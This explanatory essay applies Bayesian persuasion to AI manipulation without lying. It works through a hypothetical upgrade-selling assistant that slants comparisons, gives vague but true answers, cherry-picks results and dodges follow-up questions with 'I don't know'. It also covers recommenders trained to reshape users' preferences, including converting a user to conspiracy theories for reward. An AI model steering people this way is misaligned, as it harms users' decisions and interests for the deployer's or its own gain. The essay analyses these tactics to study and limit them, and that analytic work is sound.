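# Bayesian Persuasion as a Model of AI Manipulation Without Lying

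## How true information can steer a rational person

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of influence through information. One party, the sender, controls what a second party, the receiver, learns before she makes a decision that matters to both. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her or lie to her. It can only choose which true information reaches her. Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). They found that the sender can often change the receiver's decision even if she reasons flawlessly and knows that the sender picked the information to suit itself, a result they called surprising.

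Economists have since used the model to study advertising, voting, medical research and financial regulation. More recently, a few computer scientists have applied it to AI systems, which often have information their users lack and may have different objectives from them. They use it to describe how an AI could steer people without stating anything false.

The model needs a little vocabulary. The receiver is unsure about some fact, which economists call the state of the world. Her prior is the probability she gives each possible state before she hears from the sender, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. She gets from one to the other by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The sender's choice is a disclosure policy: a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call this rule the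 "signal", which is confusing, since in ordinary English a signal is the message itself.)

### A worked example

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The same numbers can describe an AI assistant with a free version and a paid plan. The plan suits 30 percent of users. Each user knows that figure but does not know whether the plan suits her. Buying a plan that does not suit her and passing up one that does are equally bad mistakes, so she buys if the probability that it suits her is at least one half. The assistant earns only if she buys.

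If the assistant gives her no information, her belief stays at 0.3 and she does not buy, so sales are zero. If it tells every user the truth about her own case, 30 percent buy.

The assistant can do better than either. Suppose it compares the two versions on the user's own tasks, and the choice of tasks slants the comparison. The result always favours the plan when the plan suits the user, and favours it 3/7 of the time when it doesn't. The assistant reports every result accurately.

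Take 100 users. The plan suits 30 of them, and all 30 see a favourable result. Of the other 70, 30 see a favourable result and 40 an unfavourable one. So 60 users see a favourable result, and the plan suits exactly half of them. In Bayes' rule:

posterior = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A favourable result leaves a user with a 50 percent chance that the plan suits her, and the model assumes that a user who is exactly undecided does what the sender wants. All 60 users in 100 who see a favourable result therefore buy the plan, even though everyone involved knows that it suits only 30 percent of users. If the comparison instead left her 51 percent sure, about 59 users in 100 would still buy. The 40 who see an unfavourable result know for certain that the plan doesn't suit them.

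A slant of 3/7 is the most the assistant can use and still persuade the user. With any more, a favourable result would leave her belief below one half and she would stop buying. The 60 favourable reports are believable only because the other 40 are unfavourable. If the comparison favoured the plan for everybody, it would carry no information. Dughmi and Xu (2016) make this point in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* about a prosecutor who always claims guilt. A rational judge ignores the claim and acquits.

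### Why it works, and when

A rational person's posteriors, averaged over all the messages she might get, must equal her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. No disclosure policy can therefore make users more optimistic about the plan on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit. For any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some policy produces it. A policy can still increase purchases, because a user who drops from 0.3 to 0 was not going to buy anyway, while a user who rises from 0.3 to 0.5 now buys.

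The best policy can be read from a graph with the user's probability that the plan suits her on the horizontal axis and the assistant's expected sales on the vertical. The graph is a step, at 0 for probabilities below one half and at 1 from there on. A string stretched tightly over it would run straight from the origin to the top corner of the step and then lie flat. The string traces the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Its height at the user's prior is the highest expected sales the assistant can achieve. Left of the corner, the height is twice the probability, so at a prior of 0.3 it is 0.6. The ends of the sloping segment, at probabilities 0 and 0.5, are the two posteriors that the best policy produces.

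The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the concave envelope of its payoff graph lies above the graph at the receiver's prior belief. In this example, that means any prior strictly between zero and one half. Above one half, the user buys unprompted and the assistant does best to say nothing. More generally, the sender is certain to gain if there is some information it would willingly share and a small change in the receiver's beliefs would not change her choice. The second condition nearly always holds when she has a finite number of choices. Closer alignment between their preferences does not reliably lead to more disclosure, because a better-aligned sender has more reason to inform the receiver but may also need less information to change her choice.

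### What the user gets out of it

| What the user learns | Share who buy | Share who choose rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The assistant's best comparison | 60% | 70% |
| Everything | 30% | 100% |

With no information, nobody buys, which is right for 70 users and wrong for 30. With the slanted comparison, shown in the middle row, 30 users rightly buy, 40 rightly abstain, and 30 buy a plan that does not suit them. There are still 30 mistakes, but they are now unsuitable purchases instead of missed ones. The user has received accurate information, but it is worth nothing to her because the assistant has captured all of its value.

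In this model, the assistant can never leave her worse off on average than if she had ignored it, because she can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the cause. She still loses 30 points compared with having full information. The assistant breaks no rule against stating falsehoods, but whether it manipulates her is a separate and disputed question.

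AI advice often bears on many things at once, so a single yes-or-no choice is a limited basis for conclusions about it. The upgrade example is the one-bit case of the model in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), where the state is a string of bits, ones and zeros. The user guesses the string and scores a point for each correct bit. A misaligned AI sees the whole string and sends her a message to get her to guess 1 as often as possible. She knows the policy it uses to choose the message.

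If the bits are independent, the AI repeats the upgrade trick on each one, and the user does no better than guessing from her prior. For a bit with prior probability p < 1/2 of being 1, the AI always recommends 1 when the bit is 1, and recommends 1 with probability p/(1 − p) when it is 0. If p = 0.3, that probability is again 3/7.

When bits are correlated, the user can gain from the AI's message, because a message tuned for one bit can reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos cap this gain. On each bit, count one point for the user if she is right and one for the AI if she guesses 1. The total can never exceed one plus the bit's true value, so a higher score for the AI lowers the most she can score. (In the upgrade example, 0.7 + 0.6 reaches the maximum of 1.3.) The AI can always draw a second string at random from the prior and show her both it and the true string without saying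 which is which. Where the two strings differ, both values are equally likely and she guesses 1. The AI's best policy must do at least as well as this one, which limits the user's score to at most halfway between her prior-only score and a perfect one. Since she gets at least half the bits right from her prior alone, her score is never more than 3/2 of her prior-only score.

Nobody knows yet whether 3/2 is the true limit. In the paper's best example, which has six bits, the user goes from 3.1 correct bits to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. These figures are ceilings, calculated for the sender-optimal policy that is best for the user. The result doesn't guarantee her any gain.

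### Choosing what to find out and choosing what to mention

So far the assistant has selected information by choosing what to find out: it builds a slanted comparison and reports whatever the result is. In a more familiar kind of selection, the assistant already has the answer and chooses which true statement to make. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender in this position, whose messages must be true but may be vague.

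Suppose the assistant already has data showing whether the plan suits a given user. The 3/7 rule then fails, because it requires the assistant to give 40 of the 70 unsuited users bad news, and nothing stops the assistant from giving all 70 whatever message gets people to buy. Titova and Zhang show this for the prosecutor. Users can also anticipate this. Since the assistant would always tell a suited user outright that the plan suits her, anyone who hears something vaguer concludes that it does not. Sales fall back to 30 percent, as under full disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling.

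This result depends on the facts being coarse, however. Suppose suitability depends on hours of use, and the plan is worth buying only for the heaviest 30 percent of users. The assistant tells everyone in the top 60 percent only that her usage is "above the 40th percentile". The plan suits half of them, so they all buy, and sales are back at 60 percent. The assistant cannot truthfully send that message to anyone below the line, and it has no reason to tell anyone above the line more. Titova and Zhang prove that for a choice between two actions, a sender can always match its commitment payoff this way when the state varies continuously, and can come close when there are many states, each of them improbable. Data about real users are usually fine-grained, so this is probably the more realistic case. Users can defend themselves by treating every vague statement as the worst news consistent with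 it, in which case the assistant can do no better than tell them everything.

### The commitment assumption

The 2011 model avoids these complications by assuming that the sender commits to a disclosure policy in advance and cannot alter or hide what the policy produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this assumption is strong, and they list places where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers register trials before enrolling anyone. A customer who tries a limited version of a program sees the test and its result for herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no sender can gain more without commitment than with it, so 60 percent is the most the assistant can achieve either way.

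A trained model might provide commitment simply because it is a fixed program. Dughmi and Xu treat a disclosure policy as an algorithm, possibly randomized, that takes in the state and outputs a message. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which models a user consulting several misaligned AIs, explicitly describes a developer as committing by fixing the weights of one version of a language model and deploying it. Unlike a human salesperson, who can decide on the spot to bury a bad result, a model with fixed weights keeps the same pattern of responses until the next update.

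But the theory also requires the user to know the policy, and fixed weights do not ensure that she does. In Collina and colleagues' account, she learns it indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has answered her and others before. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that receivers who have to infer the policy from observation must learn how messages and states go together, which is harder than learning how often each message appears. In the upgrade example, a user would have to find out how often the comparison favours the plan for people it does not suit. The result that she cannot lose by listening holds only if she has the policy right. If she believes this rate is 3/7 and the comparison in fact favours the plan for everyone, she always buys and is right 30 percent of the time.

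Fixed weights also don't stop an assistant from running several comparisons and showing the user only the one that sells. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a University of Toronto working paper, Arieli and Stewart (2025) split commitment into three assumptions: the receiver sees what the sender investigates, the sender discloses everything, and the sender cannot fake results. They keep only the last. Their sender runs experiments in private and shows the receiver whichever outcomes it likes, and she doesn't know how many it ran. The sender can still do as well as under full commitment, in at least one equilibrium, if two conditions hold. It must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have a "punishing" action, a reasonable response that is no better for the sender, in any state, than the actions the commitment solution leads to. Such an action always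 exists if the sender cares only about what the receiver does. For an assistant that earns from sales, the punishing action is the user declining to buy.

In the upgrade example, suppose the assistant is equally likely to be able to run one comparison or two, and shows a favourable result if it gets one. It now has to use a less slanted comparison, one that favours the plan for unsuited users about 32 percent of the time instead of 43. Taken at face value, a favourable result would make the user 57 percent confident that the plan suits her. She allows for the chance that she is seeing the better of two results, lowers her estimate to 50 percent, and buys. Her discount offsets the cherry-picking, so sales stay at 60 percent.

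The result depends on the first condition. Arieli and Stewart calculate how much risk of having no experiment to run the result can tolerate, and in the upgrade example it can tolerate none. An assistant with nothing to show must stay silent. Users must not buy when it is silent, or it would stay silent whenever the results were bad. Some users whom the plan suits therefore hear nothing and don't buy, whereas under the 60 percent policy all the users it suits buy.

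Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find a further limit on a sender who commits to one public experiment and may then run more in private. The sender gets less than its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments it can run, and if the best public experiment leaves her at a belief where showing her more could benefit the sender. If the example also had a premium tier, and a user at fifty-fifty chose the standard plan, the assistant would want to run one more test and show it only if it pointed to premium. When she saw no second test, she would suspect the assistant of hiding an unfavorable result and discount the first test.

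The two papers seem to conflict on the three-tier case because they make different assumptions about what a user does with proof she did not expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, which also covers that case, lets her disbelieve the proof. Dai and colleagues require her to accept it, which seems the better assumption about a rational person. Once Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their condition matches that of Dai and colleagues for senders who care only about the receiver's action. The original upgrade example works under either assumption, because at 0 no further evidence could change the user's mind, and at 0.5 she is already buying.

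## The case for asking first that AI not state falsehoods

The assistant in the upgrade example never states a falsehood, yet it sells twice as many paid plans as it would by telling each user the truth about her own case. A rule against false statements would not stop it. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Truthful AI* that society should start with such a rule anyway. They wrote when GPT-3, an early language model, was the state of the art, and they worried about later systems that would say whatever was most likely to produce a sale, true or not, in millions of personalised conversations.

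### Lies, honesty and truthfulness

People usually define lying as intentionally stating a falsehood that one does not believe. Evans and colleagues drop belief and intention from the definition, because it is unclear whether AI systems have either and because the harm does not depend on them. They define a lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. Such statements can be selected through training, so a chatbot rewarded for sales could learn to lie without its developer knowing.

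Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, whatever the AI's reason for making it. Suppose an AI that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if nearly every other AI in the same trade would have given a more accurate answer or said that it did not know. The standard compares the AI with other systems because judging each system by its own abilities would reward companies for deploying weak ones.

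They define honest and truthful AI systems in logical notation, where ∀S means "for every statement S" and ⇒ means "only if":

Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

An honest AI states only what it believes, so honesty guarantees truthfulness only if all its beliefs are true. Evans and colleagues call such a system "undeluded". No system that says much can be right every time, so in practice they call an AI truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids negligent ones.

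Both formulas limit what an AI may state, but neither requires it to state anything. The proposed standard would almost never require an AI to reveal a particular fact, and the AI could always stay silent.

Evans and colleagues call this narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful AI would also avoid misleading people with true statements, be clear and informative, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. They want AI to be broadly truthful too, but they think the idea is too vague to enforce, because developers would not know what the standard required and outside bodies would struggle to recognise violations.

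The upgrade assistant does well on everything except the broad test:

| Test | Result for the upgrade assistant |
|---|---|
| Does it lie? | No. It selects its comparison for its own benefit, but the result it reports is true. |
| Does it state negligent falsehoods? | No. Its reports are accurate. |
| Is it honest? | Yes. It reports the result it got. |
| Is it truthful in the narrow sense? | Yes. |
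| Is it broadly truthful? | No. It designs the comparison to sell the plan, and the result is worth nothing to the user. |

How the assistant fails the broad test depends on what the user knows. In the economic model, the user knows about the slant and allows for it, so the comparison is hard to call misleading, though it is certainly uninformative. If she thinks the comparison is fair, the assistant also misleads her.

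Whether the assistant passes the narrow test depends on its wording. Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators weight each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it. "The paid plan did better on these five tasks" is true. "The paid plan is better for you" is false for half the users who see a favourable result. "The paid plan did better on your work" falls in between, since many users would assume the assistant had picked typical tasks. So the narrow standard does catch some misleading statements, when the wording itself is misleading.

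### Why start with the narrow standard

An evaluator can check whether an AI has stated a falsehood using only the statement and the facts. To enforce a ban on harmful statements, someone would have to trace the effects of each statement well beyond the conversation, which is slow and expensive. Tracing effects would also miss people who never realise that an AI deceived them.

Another alternative is to require honesty. An evaluator would then have to find out what the AI believes, even though this requirement sounds less demanding. A developer who wanted to get around the rule could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed, or whether it believed anything. Responsibility could also become hard to assign in a network of connected systems. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, so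 that the company has arguably lied even though she was honest.

Evans and colleagues object that an honesty rule can reward self-delusion. Suppose a developer trains a sales assistant with a reward for each sale and a penalty for saying anything it doesn't believe. If "This plan suits you" sells well, the assistant can collect the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe that the plan suits everybody. It would then be honest but wrong about most of its users. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion and note that a developer could also induce it on purpose. A truthfulness rule removes the advantage because the evaluator checks whether the plan suits the user, regardless of what the assistant believes.

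A rule against stating falsehoods requires someone to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues see a serious risk that political interests would capture whoever does. On disputed questions, such as whether minimum wages cause unemployment, they would penalise overconfidence and allow almost any claim made with suitable caveats. An AI could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. It could also keep to claims that are easy to check, such as the results of surveys of economists, and act like a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone can question.

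They concede that an AI that states no falsehoods could still cherry-pick its evidence. They also expect AI to get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule, so the standard would have to rise over time. They defend asking first that AI not state falsehoods because a little trust can be used to get more.

### Asking the AI whether it is misleading you

The proposed method, truthfulness amplification, is to ask a truthful AI follow-up questions to find out whether its earlier statements were misleading. One sample question is "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" Another is whether the user would change her mind significantly if she spent a day researching the topic herself. Such questions bring misleading selection of facts under the narrow standard, which doesn't otherwise cover it, because the AI's answers can be true or false.

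Evans and colleagues also imagine a firm of "AI Auditors" that investigates whether AI systems mislead people and publishes its verdicts. A user could ask an AI whether the Auditors would judge that it had misled her in the last three minutes. If the firm had a long enough public record, one answer would be clearly true and the other negligently false.

An AI under the narrow standard can still refuse to answer. Evans and colleagues hope that refusing would look suspicious enough that most systems would answer. They don't model this, but the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller gains nothing by hiding facts if it cannot misstate what it knows and buyers treat silence as bad news. This unravelling stopped the assistant in the previous section from giving all its users the same vague message.

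For example, suppose the assistant has scored each user from 1 to 10 on how much the plan would help her. All ten scores are equally common, and users will pay more the higher they think their score is. If they took silence to mean an average score, 5.5, the assistant would gain by revealing every score of 6 or more. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so the assistant would also gain by revealing the 4s and 5s. The remaining scores would average 2, so it would reveal the 3s and then the 2s, until silence meant a score of 1.

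Ordinary sellers need some way to prove their claims, such as letting the buyer inspect the goods. An AI that users know to be truthful can prove a claim simply by stating it. A narrow rule against falsehoods could therefore lead AIs to disclose a good deal of information, even though it does not require them to.

### What follow-up questions can and cannot reveal

Amplification works best on facts the AI knows but has left out. A user told only that her usage is "above the 40th percentile", as in the previous section, can ask for her exact percentile. If the assistant refuses, she should assume the worst and decline to buy. The assistant's best strategy is then to give its heaviest users their real figures, and sales fall from 60 percent to 30 percent.

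The slanted comparison is harder to deal with, because the assistant never found out whether the plan suits her. If she asks, the truthful answer is that the chances are even, which she already knows in the model. If she asks "Is that everything you know about the topic?", the assistant can explain how it chose the tasks and then truthfully answer yes. Sales stay at 60 percent. Unravelling never starts, because the assistant's silence conceals no bad news about her. A developer who expects users to ask awkward questions may even prefer an assistant that doesn't know the answers.

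The negligence rule does not cover this case, because the assistant has stated no falsehood. Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold a developer responsible if its AI stated a falsehood for lack of information that the developer should have provided.

A user who doesn't realise that the comparison favours the plan for everyone can still protect herself by asking about the assistant's method. If she asks how often the comparison favours the plan for people it does not suit, a truthful assistant has to give the real rate or refuse, and either response should stop her buying. She can also ask how many comparisons the assistant ran before showing her this one. Truthful answers tell her the disclosure policy, which the economic model assumes she knows, and that knowledge guarantees that listening won't leave her worse off on average.

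She does not get the benefit of full information that way. She needs a fair comparison for that, and the assistant is free to refuse one. But she has some leverage. A favourable result leaves her indifferent between buying and not buying, so she loses nothing by refusing to buy until she gets a fair comparison.

All of this depends on the user thinking to ask, and the users most at risk are probably those who see no reason to. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could train an AI to ask follow-up questions automatically when they test a system, and could require that the system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. That would help establish whether a system answers truthfully under questioning, but it wouldn't prompt users to ask. A user also can't question an AI-written article the way she can question a chatbot.

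For unravelling to work, refusals must also look suspicious, but AI companies have good reasons to make some of them uninformative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user tries to discover a confidential instruction. The model declines in the same words it would use if no such instruction existed, so she can't tell from the refusal whether there is one. This protects the secret, but it also stops users from inferring bad news from a refusal. If chatbots often refuse for legitimate reasons, a user who treats every refusal as bad news will often be wrong.

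Answers about the AI itself are also hard to check. One of the sample questions is "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Without reliable tools for reading an AI's internal workings, evaluators could judge the answer only from indirect evidence, which Evans and colleagues admit would often be insufficient. "I don't know" is also hard to check, and it gives an AI an easy way to avoid unravelling, because a user cannot treat a missing answer as bad news if the AI may really not have one. A truthful AI would not say "I don't know" falsely, but an untruthful one might do so undetected. The question about the AI Auditors is easier to check, since outsiders can compare the answer with the verdicts the firm has published.

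### Developers' own rules

The big AI companies' written rules already go further than the narrow standard of not stating falsehoods. Under the rule "Do not lie", OpenAI tells its models not to mislead people by default, whether with untrue statements or by "lying by omission", which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A separate rule, "Don't have an agenda", prohibits a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI's examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints.

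The omission rule would prohibit the "above the 40th percentile" message, because the assistant withholds a figure that would change many users' minds. It would also require the assistant to mention the slant to anyone who thought the comparison was fair. It probably wouldn't require a fairer comparison, since an AI cannot withhold a result it does not have. The agenda rule may not cover the slant itself, because it concerns a model's own agenda, and the wish to sell upgrades may well belong to the business that deployed the model.

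That business can also switch off the ban on misleading users, because OpenAI classes it as a default that developers who build products on its models can override with explicit instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this from users. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." This is a false statement about what the AI knows, so OpenAI's rules are broader than the narrow standard but also allow things that it would forbid. OpenAI warns that developers who use its models to mislead people may be violating its usage policies. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness, and says OpenAI intends to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit and not for revenue.

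OpenAI has since revised the rules, most recently in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention a new section on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits, which is another part of broad truthfulness. They list no change to the rules on lying or agendas, but the August revision also included a few small changes that OpenAI did not describe.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called *Claude's Constitution*, which it describes as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and it tests the models for adherence to it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists the honesty properties tested. One is non-deception, which means not creating false impressions through framing, omission or technically true but misleading statements. Another is "truthfulness", which here means asserting only what the model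 believes, a property Evans and colleagues would call honesty.

Evans and colleagues left misleading truths out of their standard because a ban on creating false impressions is hard to apply. Someone has to judge what the listener came to believe, and perhaps why the AI chose those words. A company can tolerate some vagueness when it trains and tests its own models, but a regulator deciding whether to penalise that company would need a clearer line between selecting information and manipulating people with it.

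## When true information counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no single place to draw the line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. It considers systems that manipulate people without any designer intending it, perhaps because training rewarded clicks or because the training text contained many examples of people manipulating each other.

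Such systems can manipulate people with true statements, so checking for truth is a poor test of manipulation. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight can tell her about real, recent plane crashes. His statements meet Evans and colleagues' narrow standard but not the broad one, because they suggest that flying is more dangerous than it is. The rational receiver in the 2011 model would be harder to persuade. If she knew that he would mention crashes whether or not this flight was safe, she would learn nothing about it from his stories and would board. The tactic works only on a listener who doesn't know how he chose the stories, or who knows and is frightened anyway.

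Most accounts of deception require an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator does not have to create any false belief.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" describes manipulation along four axes, one of which is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what, with the system's decisions at one end and its reward at the other. If a path between them runs through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. But researchers often can't tell which diagram is correct, and if they looked only at the objective, they would miss a language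 model that copies manipulative talk from its training data.

A system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to learn how. The second axis, intent, separates systems that reliably pursue an incentive from those that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They take no position on whether it has a mind. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep influencing them. Other tests require access to the system's internal representation of the world, which is hard to extract from a language model.

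Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers could ask people whether a system is trying to influence them, but people may be wrong about how it works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. A rough substitute is to measure how well users understand the system, for instance by asking them to predict what it will do.

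The usual test for harm is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, if the system had not acted. To apply it, someone has to decide what would have happened instead.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four axes into a definition, because each causes problems. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, so an incentive isn't strictly necessary. A definition that left out intent would cover a system that once accidentally did something covert and harmful while exploring, but including intent would require measuring it, and researchers don't agree how. Including harm requires judging which changes in a person are bad, which is politically fraught. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn.

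Covertness comes closest to being a requirement for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that covertness is a useful indicator but point out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim recognizes it. That seems right, and if so, telling people how a system works won't always stop it from manipulating them.

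### The upgrade assistant

The upgrade assistant has an incentive, since it earns only if the user buys, and its comparison affects its revenue by changing what she believes. It also has intent in the behavioural sense, because a slant of 3/7 is the largest that still gets her to buy. If users began to insist on being 60 percent sure before buying, an assistant that was planning for sales would reduce the slant to 2/7, while one that merely had an odd way of picking tasks would keep it at 3/7.

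Whether the assistant acts covertly depends on what the user knows. In the 2011 model, she knows the disclosure policy, so nothing is hidden from her. Carroll and colleagues mention Bayesian persuasion only in passing and classify it as persuasion. If the user doesn't know the policy, the same comparison is covert. Many real users would be somewhere in between. They would know that the assistant profits from upgrades, but not how often it recommends them to people who don't need them.

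Even the open version doesn't fit the word "persuasion" well. The user would rather have a fair comparison, and the assistant won't run one. The rule above classes this as coercion, because she is aware of the influence and doesn't fully accept it, but that word is too strong when she remains free to decline.

Whether the user is harmed depends on whom we compare her with. On average she does no worse than a user who is told nothing, but she is right only 70 percent of the time, while a user who is told everything is always right. The second comparison seems fairer for a product that presents itself as an assistant, though a company could reasonably reply that it never promised a full evaluation.

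Individual users can also suffer losses that the averages don't show. Even by the more lenient standard, the assistant harms everyone who buys an unsuitable plan, because they would have turned it down if the assistant had said nothing. The choice of standard matters less when the user is mistaken about the policy, because she can then end up worse off on average than if she had heard nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model captures the incentive to manipulate, the intent and one kind of harm. It leaves out covertness, which manipulation probably requires on Carroll and colleagues' account, because it assumes the user knows the assistant's policy. An assistant that can hide its policy may be able to sell to everyone instead of to 60 percent.

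### Systems that only choose what to show

A recommender system picks which posts, videos or products a person sees. It does not have to assert anything itself, so a rule against stating falsehoods barely applies to it, even if some of the posts are false.

Companies traditionally built myopic recommenders, which show whatever is most likely to get a click now. Several, including YouTube and Meta, have explored reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a longer period. One motive was to reduce clickbait, which gets clicks but later makes users trust the platform less.

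A recommender that optimizes over a longer horizon can also gain by changing the user's tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, because more content exists for them or because people who have them click more readily. Engagement figures don't measure this change, so a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would score well as long as the new ones kept her clicking.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him. The paper also proves a more general result for users with two possible sets of preferences. If a lasting change in a user's preferences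 would yield more reward per step than the system could ever get without it, making that change is the best strategy over a long enough period. Planning over a shorter period can remove this incentive, but it brings back the incentive to show clickbait.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulates how such a change might come about. Each simulated user picks one item from a short list, called a slate. The slate also changes her beliefs about what content will be available later, and she shifts her preferences to suit what she expects to see. A user who saw mostly football, for example, would expect more football and come to like it more, and her expectation could be perfectly accurate.

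They scored each recommender on engagement and on how much users would have valued the same items under two sets of preferences: their initial ones, and the "natural" ones they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. The penalised versions lost points in training for straying from the initial and natural preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Sum |
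|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one narrow region. The choices users ended up making had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic system pushed their tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

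Carroll and colleagues built the incentive into this environment by making users more predictable in certain regions of taste, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them there. They say they chose the setup so that reinforcement learning would act on that incentive. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does in real products. The penalised system's high total is also unsurprising, since the total adds up the same three scores that the system was trained to maximise. Its engagement was about 30 percent lower than the unpenalised version's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would probably disagree.

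A further problem is that a real company cannot observe its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues tried estimating them from past choices. The estimates ranked the systems in the right order, but they put one unpenalised system's total score at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have since altered what real people see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. For a week, a browser extension re-ranked their feeds to show some users fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others more.

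People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. Taken at face value, each is equal in size to at least three years of the long-run American trend. Neither change in exposure significantly affected engagement. The intervention scores high on the covertness axis because 74.2 percent of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they had all installed the extension and agreed to take part.

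A larger and longer experiment found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, and a broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Most other outcomes did not detectably change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the platforms' usual rankings don't always hold attention best.

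One of the five rankings added posts from reliable news sources, and it reduced polarization without any detectable gain in news knowledge. In the persuasion model, information changes what people do by changing what they believe. The result is weak evidence that the ranking changed participants' feelings without changing their beliefs, because they may have learned things that the survey didn't ask about.

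In both experiments, researchers chose what to promote. Selection alone can shift attitudes, and in the X study this happened mostly without people noticing. The results don't show that a commercial recommender has learned to do this to increase its reward.

### When preferences change

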